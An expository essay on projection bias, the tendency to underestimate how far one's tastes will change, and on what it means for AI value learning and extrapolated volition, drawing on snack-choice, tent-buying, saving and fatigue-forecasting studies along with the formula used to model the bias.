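# Extrapolating idealised preferences when people mispredict their own future tastes

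## What is being extrapolated, and how forecasts of one's own tastes enter

People show projection bias when they foresee which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far, so their predictions are too close to their current tastes. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) collected evidence of this error from medicine, shopping and addiction, and modelled it formally. The bias is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people want, because some proposals would have a system serve the wishes people would hold after learning more and reflecting, instead of the wishes they state or act on now.

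In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered late in the afternoon a week later. The employees chose in advance from an apple, a banana, crisps, nuts and a chocolate bar. Someone choosing a snack for half past four can expect to be hungry then, but employees who had just eaten asked for fruit more often than hungry employees choosing for the same hour.

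Suppose an AI assistant places the order, and its designers want it to serve her. It could order the apple because she asked for it. It could order the chocolate bar because it predicts she will want chocolate when the time comes. Or it could work out what she would ask for today if she understood how hungry she was going to be. That could be either snack, since some people foresee a craving and still prefer to be given an apple. Only the last two policies require knowledge of next week, and her own forecast of next week is biased in a known direction.

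### Tastes, states and value learning

A preference is a ranking of options. The worker prefers the apple if she would take it when offered both snacks. A taste is how much she values a single option. It depends on her state, meaning whatever determines her tastes at the time. Hunger is a state that changes within hours. Loewenstein and colleagues use "state" more broadly, to include addiction built up by past consumption, mood, peer pressure, and how accustomed a patient has become to dialysis. The options can also vary, and include eating a snack, owning an object, and living with an illness.

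The worker's current taste for chocolate is how much she values it now, after lunch. Her true future taste is how much she will value it next week, when she is hungry, and her predicted taste is how much she now expects to value it then. Under projection bias, her predicted taste lies between the other two.

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from their choices, statements or ratings, so that programmers don't have to write it all down. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a model of how a person chooses and looks for the goals that best explain their observed behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it.

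Inferred preferences depend heavily on the assumed model of choice. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe the usual assumption that people choose optimally apart from random noise. Random errors tend to cancel out as observations accumulate, but systematic errors recur in the same direction. If someone keeps missing the option she prefers for the same reason, the algorithm may infer that she does not prefer it. Their example is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Evans and his co-authors therefore included false beliefs and the pull of immediate rewards in their model of the chooser, but not mispredicted tastes.

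In learning from human ratings, people compare two outputs of an AI system and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to score outputs as those people would, and developers train the system to get high scores. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that such methods treat users' choices as reflecting their true preferences, and asks whether behaviour alone could ever reveal a user's bias.

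### Extrapolated volition and the fully informed self

A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew more and had reflected further. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a collective version as the goal for the first superintelligent AI. He defines it, in what he calls poetic terms, as humanity's "wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". The collective version keeps what people's extrapolated wishes have in common. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so it is not a simple majority vote.

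Forecasts of taste appear early in that essay. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where an extrapolation is unpredictable, and gives the example of wanting a banana tomorrow. A person might predictably want one, predictably not want one, or have a 30 percent chance of wanting one. In this example, the machine predicts what the person will want tomorrow, whatever the person says about it today.

Recent papers still use the proposal as a starting point, but often depart from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) also moves away from revealed preference (what people's choices show) towards an idealised target, but would not let even extrapolated wishes override constraints such as honesty.

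Philosophers had long worked with a similar idea about the good of a single person. On the full-information account, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the lives open to her. Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's critique of the account, calls this better-informed self an "Ideal Advisor". Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both, and finds versions of it in Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton. In one of Sobel's examples, a man who has no desire for pineapple, but would love it if he tried it, would still benefit from eating some.

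Sobel consults the informed self because its desires rest on an accurate understanding of what an option would be like. He compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the organisers clear the palate between flavours and keep the taster about equally hungry for each. Keeping hunger steady makes the flavours comparable, but the result then describes the taster's liking at that level of hunger. A tasting straight after a large meal might give a different ranking.

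The office worker's extrapolated preferences therefore depend a good deal on what "knowing more" includes. The full-information account requires her advisor to grasp what eating chocolate is like when one is hungry. Yudkowsky illustrates the phrase with a fact about the outside world, the location of a diamond. An extrapolation that added only facts of that kind would not change her forecast of her own appetite.

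### Where the forecast gets in

When a worker orders an apple for half past four next week, her order reflects a forecast of what she will want then. An algorithm that treats the order as her actual value for the apple at that time mistakes a forecast for a taste. The same goes for a summer holiday booked in midwinter and for groceries bought on an empty stomach. A designer cannot count on such errors to cancel out. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model of durable goods, a person whose liking for a tent varies from day to day, and who has one chance to buy it, is as likely to err by buying as by not buying. If she has repeated chances, and returns are harder than purchases, she buys too much on average. A system that learned from her purchases alone would then tend to overestimate how much she likes tents.

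Stated wishes also depend on forecasts of one's own tastes. After a huge dinner, people say they will skip breakfast, but by morning they are hungry again. A more serious example is a living will, in which a healthy person specifies which treatments to give or withhold in a later illness. Loewenstein and his co-authors cite a 1988 study in which Slevin and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life. Ten percent of healthy respondents said yes, compared with 42 percent of cancer patients. The figures compare different people, so they do not show that any one person's answer changed, but they are what one would expect if healthy people underestimate how much they will value a day of life when they are close to death.

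The last way these forecasts enter is through ratings of outcomes the rater has not lived through. Someone who compares two treatment plans, or two proposals for moving to another city, is rating an experience in advance, although many ratings of AI output, such as whether a sum is correct, involve no such forecast. Health researchers have collected ratings of experiences in advance for decades. Sackett and Torrance reported in 1978 that people who were not patients rated the quality of life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated their own at 0.56. The two groups might read the scale differently, but Loewenstein and his co-authors cite work by Baron and colleagues in which more precise scales widened the gap.

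Extrapolated volition inherits the error from whichever of these records it starts with. The error can also arise during the extrapolation. If the procedure models the worker as she is after lunch, adds some facts, and asks this modelled worker what she wants for next week, the modelled worker has to forecast her own tastes while she is full.

### Three things that look like projection bias

**Ignorance of outside facts.** Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would ask for box B. The office worker already has the outside facts. She knows the day, the hour and the snacks on offer, and she can expect to be hungry, but she misjudges how much the hunger will change her liking for chocolate. The formal model of projection bias likewise assumes that people foresee their later state correctly but underestimate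 its effect on their tastes. Loewenstein and his co-authors add that it would make little difference if people underestimated the change of state instead.

**Present bias** is extra weight on immediate costs and benefits. In Read and van Leeuwen's worked example, a healthy option yields 25 units of utility in the period when it arrives and 200 in the next, while an unhealthy one yields 100 in each. A person who counts everything after the present at half its value scores the two options as follows.

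| | Healthy option | Unhealthy option |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 | 100 + ½ × 100 = 150 |
| Available one period from now | ½ × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | ½ × (100 + 100) = 100 |

She plans to take the healthy option and then takes the unhealthy one, although she predicted all four utilities correctly. She may even foresee the switch, as Ulysses did when he arranged to resist the Sirens.

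What the assistant should do depends on this distinction. Suppose it has watched the worker order an apple and then, a week later, reach for the chocolate bar. If she had underestimated her hunger, that is a reason to order chocolate next time. If she had foreseen the hunger and wanted protection from it, that is a reason to bring the apple and leave the chocolate behind. Both errors seem to have affected the workers in Amsterdam, since even those who were hungry on both occasions moved towards the unhealthy snacks once they could have one immediately. The two errors are easier to tell apart in other settings, such as saving. Projection bias leads people to save less than they planned while their wealth is rising and more than they planned while it is falling, and Loewenstein and colleagues propose using that reversal to distinguish it from a present bias that people fail to foresee.

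**A considered change of values.** In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred felt less hatred, he would disown the wish and be horrified that he had held it. He would be moving towards a standard he already accepts. The worker's appetite for chocolate, by contrast, comes with hunger and fades when she has eaten, without any argument persuading her. Slower changes are harder to classify. Years of illness, or of getting used to a high income, can change both what a person enjoys and what she thinks worth pursuing. The model of projection bias doesn't specify why a taste changes, so it would also fit a person who underestimates how far her values will move, though whether anyone should act on the later values is a separate question.

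### Size, observation and authority

To correct the worker's order, an assistant would need to know how strong her bias is. A large correction would make her forecast worse if she predicts her later taste almost perfectly, but if she mostly projects her present appetite, her order is weak evidence of what she will want next week. The strength of the bias may also differ between people and between states. Someone who misjudges thirst only slightly could be very wrong about a drug she has never taken.

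Measuring the bias requires comparing her forecast with something, most naturally her true future taste, but that is not recorded. The assistant sees her order and perhaps a different choice later, or a rating. Present bias can distort the later choice, as it did in the snack example, so what she takes at half past four does not reliably show how much she values it, and more data of the same kind may not help.

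Even if we knew exactly how much she will like the chocolate, we would still have to decide whether that liking should settle the order. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which reinterprets human ratings to allow for known biases, raises the question of what its own method recovers if a person neither expressed nor chose her supposed true preference. It responds by reinterpreting ratings only where long-running psychological experiments have found people choosing less rationally. Loewenstein and colleagues treat projection bias as a pure error throughout their analysis, but add a caution at the end. People who underestimate how well they would adapt to paraplegia may therefore take more care to avoid it, and making their forecasts accurate could remove some of that care.

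## A formula for predictions that fall between present and future tastes

Loewenstein and colleagues wrote the error as a formula. Take someone who is now in state s' and wants to know how much she will value an option c at a later time, when she will be in state s. Her predicted taste is

ũ(c,s|s') = (1 − α) u(c,s) + α u(c,s')

Here u is utility, a number for how much she values an option at the moment she has it. On the right-hand side, u(c,s) is her true future taste and u(c,s') is her current taste. On the left, the tilde marks a prediction and the vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the value she expects in state s, given that she is now in state s'.

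A person's prediction of her future taste is a weighted average of her current taste and her actual future taste. The bias parameter α, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on her current taste. She predicts correctly if α is 0 and expects no change if α is 1. In between, she foresees a fraction 1 − α of the change. With an α of 0.25, someone whose enjoyment of coffee will rise by 8 units expects it to rise by 6.

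Schilbach (2020), in *State-dependent preferences, projection and attribution bias*, a lecture for an economics course at MIT, gives the example of a woman who would pay $5 for a burger when hungry and $1 when full. She is full now but will be hungry tonight. With an α of 3/4, she predicts that a burger tonight will be worth $2 to her, which is a quarter of $5 plus three quarters of $1. She would therefore refuse to pay $3 now for tonight's burger, even though it would be worth $5 to her then. Conversely, when hungry, she would predict a value of $4 for a burger that she will eat when full, and she might pay $3 for something worth $1.

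Loewenstein and colleagues model predicted tastes as a fixed weighted average of current and future tastes, which they call "simple projection bias". They chose the average because it is simple, and the evidence that predictions fall between current and future tastes does not establish this exact formula. In a 2002 working paper, they note that economists had already used a very similar formula for the curse of knowledge, people's tendency to overestimate how many others know what they know. They suggest that both errors might come from starting at a convenient reference point, here one's present taste, and adjusting too little.

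### Plans that change without new information

Most decisions affect more than one later date. In the standard economic account, a person compares whole plans by adding up the utility that each would give her over time:

U = Σ δ^τ u(c_τ, s_τ)

The sum runs over all dates τ from today onwards, and δ is a discount factor, at most 1, which can give later dates less weight. A person with projection bias adds up her predicted tastes instead:

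Ũ = Σ δ^τ ũ(c_τ, s_τ | s_t)

Here s_t is her state on the day she makes the plan. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that she makes no other mistake. She knows which states her choices will lead to, and she picks the plan that is best according to her forecasts. But these forecasts are all biased towards her current state. When that state changes, every forecast shifts, and a different plan may look best to her even though she has learned nothing new about the world.

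*Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (Kaufmann, 2021) shows this happening within a single day. Anna, a student with an exam tomorrow, gains 3 units of utility from every hour of study. The unpleasantness of studying rises as she tires, from 0 units per hour at the start to 2 after two hours and 3 after three, so she should stop after three hours. Her α is 0.5, so she expects the unpleasantness after e hours to be halfway between e and its current level, and she plans to stop when that expected level reaches 3.

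| Hours studied so far | Expected cost of going on after e hours | Planned total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ × (e + 0) | 6 hours |
| 2 | ½ × (e + 2) | 4 hours |
| 3 | ½ × (e + 3) | 3 hours |

Anna's plans are wrong all day, yet she ends up studying for the right length of time because she judges her fatigue accurately when she decides to stop. If she had bound herself in the morning to six hours, she would have gained 18 units and lost 18 to fatigue, for a net gain of zero, compared with 4.5 from three hours. Commitments can help people with present bias keep to a sensible plan, but this one would have held Anna to a mistaken plan.

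Her luck depends on each hour having its own reward. Another of Kaufmann's students, Alice, has a college application that takes six hours and is worth 12 units if she finishes it and nothing otherwise. The work will cost her 18 units, so she should not begin. With an α of 0.5, she predicts a cost of only 9 while she is rested, and starts. After an hour, she predicts that the remaining five will cost 11.25, which is more than she first expected for all six. Her estimate peaks at 12 after two hours, which is just low enough that she continues and finishes at a loss. If the application had been worth 11, she would have given up after about fifty minutes and earned nothing.

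Loewenstein and colleagues prove in the working paper that a person with simple projection bias will keep to her plans if her state never changes how much better one option is than another. Their example is a student who takes up smoking at college and intends to quit when she graduates. If she underestimates only how much smoking will damage her health, she may be wrong to start, but she will still quit on schedule. If she underestimates how strongly she will crave cigarettes, she may go on smoking after graduation. So a person can carry out all her plans and still have badly mispredicted how her life would feel.

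### Habits and saving

Some states result from a person's own earlier choices. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model of habit, a person's utility depends on how far her consumption is above her habit, which is a running average of her past consumption with more weight on recent periods. A higher habit reduces her enjoyment of any given level of spending and makes each extra dollar matter more to her. Both effects are reasons to start low and spend a little more each year. A person with projection bias underestimates both, so she plans to spend too much early in life and too little later.

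In a three-period example, a woman has 180 units of money and begins with no habit. In each later period, her habit is whatever she spent in the period before. Her utility in each period is the logarithm of her spending minus her habit. There is no interest or discounting, and α is 0.5.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 20 | 50 | 110 |
| Her plan in period 1 | 28 | 54 | 98 |
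| What she actually spends | 28 | 57 | 95 |

She overspends at the start because she does not fully foresee that 28 will come to feel normal. By period 2 it does, and extra spending in both remaining periods looks more valuable than it did when she made her plan. The effect is stronger for period 2, when she had planned to stay closer to her habit, so she spends 57 instead of 54 and saves less than she intended.

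Loewenstein and colleagues prove this shortfall in saving for three periods, assuming that people do not become more averse to risk as they get richer, an assumption most economists would accept as realistic. They expect the shortfall to hold over longer lives but have not proved it. Their results also leave out people who begin with habits more expensive than they can afford. The best plan for such people may start with cutting back, and the two mistakes can then have opposite effects on saving.

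As a person gets used to spending more, she also values income more. Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate this in the working paper with someone who has 60 years to live, earns $1,000 in each year she works, and has an α of 1, so she expects no change in her tastes. At first she plans to work for 27 years and spend $450 a year. A year later, being used to $450, she plans to work for 29 years and spend $484 a year from then on. The year after that, she plans on 30 years and $501, and in the end she never retires. The case is extreme, and Loewenstein and colleagues are wary of it. In their model she gets used to money but never to free time, and in the published version they cite evidence that people predict their retirement dates fairly well.

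### Buying a tent

Other states, such as mood, go up and down by themselves. Someone thinking of buying a tent will like it more on some days than on others. Let m be the average value to her of a day's use, D the number of days the tent will last, and P its price in the same units. The tent's true net value to her is Dm − P. How much she likes it on the day she is in the shop should make no difference, since Loewenstein and colleagues assume that each day's liking is independent of the last and that she cannot use the tent on the day she buys it.

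With projection bias, today's liking does make a difference. If she values a day's use at m1 today, she expects an average later day to be worth (1 − α)m + αm1. Adding this up over D days and subtracting the price gives

D[(1 − α)m + αm1] − P = Dm + αD(m1 − m) − P

The term αD(m1 − m) is her error. It grows with the strength of the bias, how long the tent lasts, and the gap between her liking today and her average liking.

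Suppose a tent lasts 100 days, has an average daily value of 1 to a buyer and costs 110, and let α be 0.4. The tent's net value to her is 100 − 110 = −10, so she should not buy it. On a fine day, when her liking is 1.5, she overestimates its value by 0.4 × 100 × 0.5 = 20. Its net value then seems to be +10, and she buys it. On a dull day, when her liking is 0.5, she underestimates its value by the same amount. If the price were 90, the net value would be +10 but would seem to be −10 on that day.

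Repeated visits to the shop make her more likely to buy, because she can reverse a decision not to buy by coming back, but she can't reverse a purchase if the shop does not take returns. At a price of 110, she buys on the first day that her liking reaches 1.25. If that happens on one day in ten and she visits on twenty separate days, there is an 88 percent chance that she buys a tent she should not have bought. At a price of 90, when she ought to buy, she does so if her liking is at least 0.75. If it falls below that on one day in ten, the chance that she still has no tent after two visits is only 1 percent.

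Easy returns would let her undo the purchase. Loewenstein and colleagues see this as an argument for cooling-off laws, which allow buyers to cancel certain purchases within a few days. If returned goods cost sellers money, such laws also give them less reason to work customers into a passing enthusiasm.

In the working paper, Loewenstein and colleagues add a version in which the novelty wears off. If each day's use is worth 1 percent less than the one before, 100 days with a tent that starts at a value of 1 are worth about 63. With an α of 0.4, a buyer in an average mood would value them at about 78. She overvalues the tent even on an ordinary day because she expects too much of her first enthusiasm to last. People undervalue things they gradually grow to like, so they buy too little of them. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that sellers may use free trials to counter this.

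### Whether people know they are doing it

The woman in these examples doesn't know that her forecast is wrong. Loewenstein and colleagues think this follows from the nature of the error. If she knew that $2 was too low a value for tonight's burger, she would predict a higher one. Present bias is different because a person can foresee her own lapse.

She can, however, know that she tends to make this kind of mistake. A shopper may be aware that she always buys too much when she is hungry, and still believe each time that she will eat everything in the basket. Loewenstein and colleagues cite common advice, such as never shopping on an empty stomach or counting to ten before answering in anger, as a sign that many people have this general awareness. Some people may also make their own rules, such as never buying a car on the first visit to a dealer. Their model leaves out this "sophisticated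 projection bias", but it matters when interpreting behaviour, because a person who follows a good rule may choose well even though her forecasts are as biased as anyone's.

Experience does not seem to remove the error. People mispredict the effects of hunger, even though it is about as familiar as a state can be. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe an experiment by Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, in which "buyers' agents" earned money by buying an object from its owner as cheaply as they could. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, and the agents underestimated this and bid too low. They got feedback after each of five rounds, and their bids rose towards the most profitable level. When the experimenters replaced the object with another of similar value, the agents went back to bidding too low. Loewenstein and colleagues report in the working paper that the agents were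 no quicker to raise their bids the second time.

The agents had apparently learned what to pay for one object without learning how ownership changes people's tastes. Giving each agent a mug to keep before the experiment began reduced the error a good deal. This suggests that being in a state helps people predict its effects. However, the agents were predicting what other people would want, which may be a slightly different skill from predicting one's own wants.

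### Where the simple formula fails

The formula uses the same α for every kind of state, so someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would have to be exactly as bad at predicting her tastes when thirsty as her tastes when addicted. Loewenstein and colleagues call their definition too restrictive for general use, both for this reason and because α cannot depend on a person's current state. A full person may be good at imagining hunger while a hungry person is bad at imagining fullness. In the burger example, she might predict $4.50 for tonight's burger while full, which is nearly right, but predict $4 while hungry for a burger that will be worth $1. Her α would have to be 1/8 for the first prediction and 3/4 for the second.

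An appendix to the 2002 working paper contains two looser definitions. Loewenstein and colleagues first allow each kind of state its own α, so a person could have 0.1 for thirst and 0.8 for cocaine. This requires her utility to be a sum of separate parts, one affected by thirst and another by addiction. The definition does not fit states that interact, as when tiredness makes hunger harder to bear, and it still gives a person the same α whether she is full or hungry.

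When only one kind of state is changing, the more general definition, which has no α, requires a person's prediction to lie somewhere between her current taste and her true future taste. Her prediction of the value she will put on having a little more of something must also lie between the current and true future values, so that she foresees the direction in which her willingness to trade one thing for another will move. The definition also requires her prediction to be further from the truth the more her future taste differs from her current one. The authors consider this last condition natural but say that none of the evidence they know of directly implies it.

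Without α, a prediction can't be converted into an exact future value. If a woman who is full values a burger at $1 and predicts that one tonight will be worth $2 to her, the general definition implies only that its true value is at least $2. Concluding that it is $5 requires the simple formula and an estimate of α.

Even the general definition assumes that people correctly predict the direction of the change, and noise may be an exception. Loewenstein and colleagues cite studies in which people seem to expect to get used to a noise, but it irritates them more and more. Suppose a man rates the misery of traffic noise outside his window at 2 today, expects it to fall to 1 within a year, and finds that it has risen to 3. His prediction doesn't lie between 2 and 3, so no α from 0 to 1 can produce it. A correction that assumed projection bias would move his forecast further from the truth, because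 it would enlarge the improvement he expects. Loewenstein and colleagues knew of no other such case, but they reviewed the evidence two decades ago.

### Misjudging the state and misjudging its effect

Loewenstein and colleagues can treat these two errors as nearly the same because a state in their model is only a label for a set of tastes. Suppose hunger is scored from 0 to 1 and a burger is worth $1 plus $4 times the score. The full woman with an α of 3/4 expects her hunger to be 1 tonight and predicts that a burger will be worth $2 to her. Another woman, who understands the effects of hunger perfectly but expects a score of only 0.25, also predicts $2. Both would accept and refuse the same offers for tonight's burger, so those choices can't reveal which woman is making which error.

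This equivalence depends on the taste moving in only one direction as the state changes. A biscuit might be worth $1 to someone who is full, $3 to someone who is slightly hungry, and $1 again to someone who is ravenous and wants a meal. A full person who will be ravenous tonight, but expects to be only slightly hungry, predicts that the biscuit will be worth $3 to her. Under the formula she would predict $1 whatever her α, since the biscuit is worth $1 to her both now and tonight.

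Identical predictions can need different corrections. The woman who expects a hunger of 0.25 does not know that a meeting will run through lunch. If an assistant with access to her calendar told her, she would value the burger correctly. The woman who already knows about the meeting might do better to recall the last time she missed lunch, or to wait until she is hungry to decide. An assistant that confused the two women could also correct too much. If it told the first woman about the meeting and then raised her new forecast to allow for projection bias, the corrected value would be above $5.

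Smoking shows how hard it can be to tell which mistake people are making. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey of American high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day. Only 15 percent predicted that they might be smoking in five years, but 42 percent still were. Some may have thought they would not become addicted, and a warning about the odds could have helped them. Others may have known the odds but underestimated the craving or overestimated their own willpower. Heavy smokers, who already knew what craving was like, were also too optimistic. Of these, 68 percent expected to be smoking five years later, but 80 percent were still smoking at least half a pack a day. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask the students how likely they thought they were to become addicted and how hard they thought it would then be to stop.

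## How experiments measure the size of the bias

Under the formula, people foresee only a fraction 1 − α of the change in their tastes. Suppose a woman values a burger at $1 now and predicts that tonight it will be worth $3 to her, a change of $2. Her prediction is equally consistent with an α of 0 and a true change of $2, an α of 0.5 and a true change of $4, or an α of 0.75 and a true change of $8. Researchers could question ten thousand people like her and learn the predicted change very precisely, but no amount of data of this kind would identify α.

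They could wait and see what she chooses in the evening, but present bias can distort that choice. Alternatively, they could have her predict the same evening twice, once in state s₁ and once in state s₂. Both predictions contain the term (1 − α)u(c,s), which is her true future taste multiplied by its weight, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

ũ(c,s|s₁) − ũ(c,s|s₂) = α[u(c,s₁) − u(c,s₂)]

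α is the difference between the two predictions divided by the difference between the two current tastes. Suppose a burger is worth $5 to someone when she is hungry and $1 when she is full, and she will be moderately hungry tonight. If she predicts that tonight's burger will be worth $4.50 when she is hungry and $1.50 when she is full, her predictions differ by $3 and her current tastes by $4, so α is 0.75. An unbiased forecaster would make the same prediction both times, so her α would be 0. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the burger will actually be worth tonight.

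The method requires α to be the same in both current states. If hungry people are better forecasters than full people, the true future taste has a different weight in each prediction and no longer cancels. α can differ if one of the current states is also the future state. Someone who is hungry now and will be hungry tonight predicts correctly whatever her α, because her current and future tastes are the same, so a full person's prediction can be judged against hers. Researchers must also measure both current tastes, on a scale with equal units throughout. If they compare different people, the groups should differ only in their state.

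### Snacks ordered when hungry and when full

Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment has this form. They had four groups of 50 employees, and varied both whether people were hungry when they ordered and whether they would be hungry when the snack arrived a week later. Late afternoon stood for hunger and the time just after lunch for fullness. These are the percentages who ordered an unhealthy snack:

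| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when ordering | 78% | 42% |
| Full when ordering | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the 78 and 26 percent as true preferences, because people in those groups were choosing for the state they were already in. On that reading, hunger raises demand for unhealthy snacks by 52 percentage points. Full people ordering for a time when they would be hungry fell 22 points short of 78, so their α is 22/52, or about 0.42. Hungry people ordering for a time when they would be full were 16 points above 26, so their α is 16/52, or about 0.31.

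Neither paper contains this arithmetic. Read and van Leeuwen report "empathy gaps" of 30 and 36 points, but those figures measure the change people allowed for. The bias is the remainder of the 52 points.

The share of a group that orders chocolate is an indirect measure of how much its members want it. The same increase in appetite may change more people's choices when a group is evenly split than when nearly everyone has already chosen chocolate. Researchers often allow for this by converting each share to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of unhealthy to healthy choices. The two estimates then become 0.44 and 0.31, so the choice of scale makes little difference here.

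If the gap between 0.42 and 0.31 is real, a single α understates the bias of full people and overstates that of hungry people. Read and van Leeuwen had reasons to expect a gap in either direction. States such as hunger or curiosity take up little of most people's time, so people may seldom think about them and be bad at foreseeing them. But hungry people may be too absorbed in their hunger to think about next week.

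The data are too thin to settle whether α differs between the two groups whose hunger was going to change. In a group of 50, one person's choice is 2 percentage points, which moves an estimate of α by about 0.04. (A table in the paper has 44 percent where the other figures imply 42, and using 44 would raise the 0.31 estimate to 0.35.) Sampling error could move each estimate up or down by about 0.3. A single α of 0.37 would predict 59 and 45 percent for these groups, and the experiment found 56 and 42. Read and van Leeuwen's own test is also consistent with a single α. If α is the same for everyone, being hungry while ordering should add the same number of percentage points whichever time the order is for, and they found no significant departure from that.

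They also estimated the effect of hunger on the orders, which was 0.19 for hunger when ordering and 0.32 for hunger at delivery. Under the formula, the ratio of these effects is α to 1 − α, which again gives an α of about 0.37. But the two effects did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not rule out an α of 0.5.

### What the later choices add

A week later, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again on the spot. Working back from the rates at which people switched, these are the shares who took an unhealthy snack:

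| | Ordered unhealthy | Took unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, then hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full, then hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry, then full | 42% | 82% |
| Full, then full | 26% | 70% |

Present bias shows most clearly in people whose state was the same on both occasions. Those who were full both times shifted toward unhealthy snacks by 44 percentage points. A researcher who treated the later choices as true future tastes would badly misjudge the people who were hungry first and full later. When hungry, 78 percent of them wanted an unhealthy snack and 42 percent expected to want one when full, but 82 percent then took one. No α from 0 to 1 can produce a prediction of 42 percent from a current taste of 78 percent and a future taste of 82 percent.

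The later choices were also related to the earlier ones. Among people who were hungry on the second occasion, those who had ordered while hungry took more unhealthy snacks than those who had ordered while full. Read and van Leeuwen think people anchored on their earlier order, although the experimenters told them they could have anything and claimed not to know what they had ordered. In both groups, 82 percent of the people who had ordered a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one, but fewer people had ordered a healthy snack in the group that ordered while hungry.

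A later Dutch experiment, described in Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008), found a smaller shift. About half the participants said they would choose fruit, and a week later 27 percent switched to a candy bar or waffle, while over 90 percent of those who had planned on an unhealthy snack still chose one. Comparing intentions with later choices cannot separate projection bias from present bias without varying how hungry people are when they state their intentions.

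Comparing advance orders with each other avoids the problem, since every snack is then a week away and none is an immediate temptation. One rival explanation remains, which is that a hungry worker might predict next week's appetite perfectly but care less, while she is hungry, about eating well next week. She would then order chocolate without making a mistake. Read and van Leeuwen recorded what people wanted to receive, which is only indirect evidence of what they expected to want.

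### Forecasts of one's own fatigue

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, asked people directly for predictions and paid them for accurate ones. They recruited 1,566 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had them count how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters. Each round took about 75 seconds. Fresh workers had done 5 rounds when they answered the main question, and tired workers had done 20.

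Workers stated the most additional rounds they would do for a bonus, and a computer then drew a number at random from 0 to 100. If the draw was below a worker's number, she had to do the drawn number of rounds for the bonus. Otherwise she did no more work and got no bonus. Her best answer was her true limit, because a higher number could commit her to more work than the bonus was worth and a lower one could make her miss a deal she would have liked. Fresh workers named an average of 21.3 rounds for $2, or 10.6 per dollar, while tired workers named 20.4 for $3, or 6.8 per dollar.

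After 5 rounds, a further 298 workers predicted how many extra rounds they would accept for $3 once they had done 20. They predicted 22.1 on average but accepted 17.0, so their forecasts were about 30 percent too high. A forecast within 5 rounds of the eventual answer earned a bonus, which 93 people missed by forecasting too high and 23 by forecasting too low.

The 30 percent figure looks less secure when the forecasts are compared with the choices of tired workers who did the same work but made no forecast. Those workers accepted 20.4 rounds, only 1.7 fewer than the forecasts, and the difference is no larger than its standard error. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch infer that making a forecast seems to have lowered people's later willingness to work, but add that their experiment was not designed to study this.

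They use the same small difference to argue that fresh workers had a fairly good idea of how tedious the task would become. But if a forecast of 22.1 is close to the truth for tired workers generally, then projection bias is also small, because underestimating the tedium and projection bias would both make the forecast too high.

A forecast that is 30 percent too high also does not mean an α of 0.3. The percentage compares the error with the number of rounds the person ends up accepting, while α compares it with the change in her taste. Finding α requires the number of rounds that fresh workers would have accepted for $3, and they answered only for $2. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch calculate elsewhere in the paper that it would be about 26 if the burden of extra work rises with the square of the number of rounds. On that assumption, a rough calculation gives the following:

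| Standard for the true later taste | Change in taste | Error in forecast | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' own later answer (17.0) | 9.1 rounds | 5.1 rounds | 0.56 |
| Tired workers who made no forecast (20.4) | 5.7 rounds | 1.7 rounds | 0.29 |

Unfamiliarity could account for some of the error in either row. The forecasters had never done 20 rounds, so they might have been wrong about how it would feel even if their current state had no influence on their forecasts. Present bias could also have contributed, since the later answer was about work to be done immediately. The bonus for accuracy tended to reduce the measured error, because a worker could earn it by making her later answer match her forecast.

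### Guesses about other people

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch dealt with unfamiliarity by having a separate set of people, the predictors, guess how much work the others had accepted. The predictors did the same counting task, so after 20 rounds they had been both fresh and tired. These are the averages, in rounds per dollar:

| | Guess about fresh workers (true figure 10.6) | Guess about tired workers (true figure 6.8) |
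|---|---|---|
| Fresh predictors | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Tired predictors | 8.4 | 6.7 |

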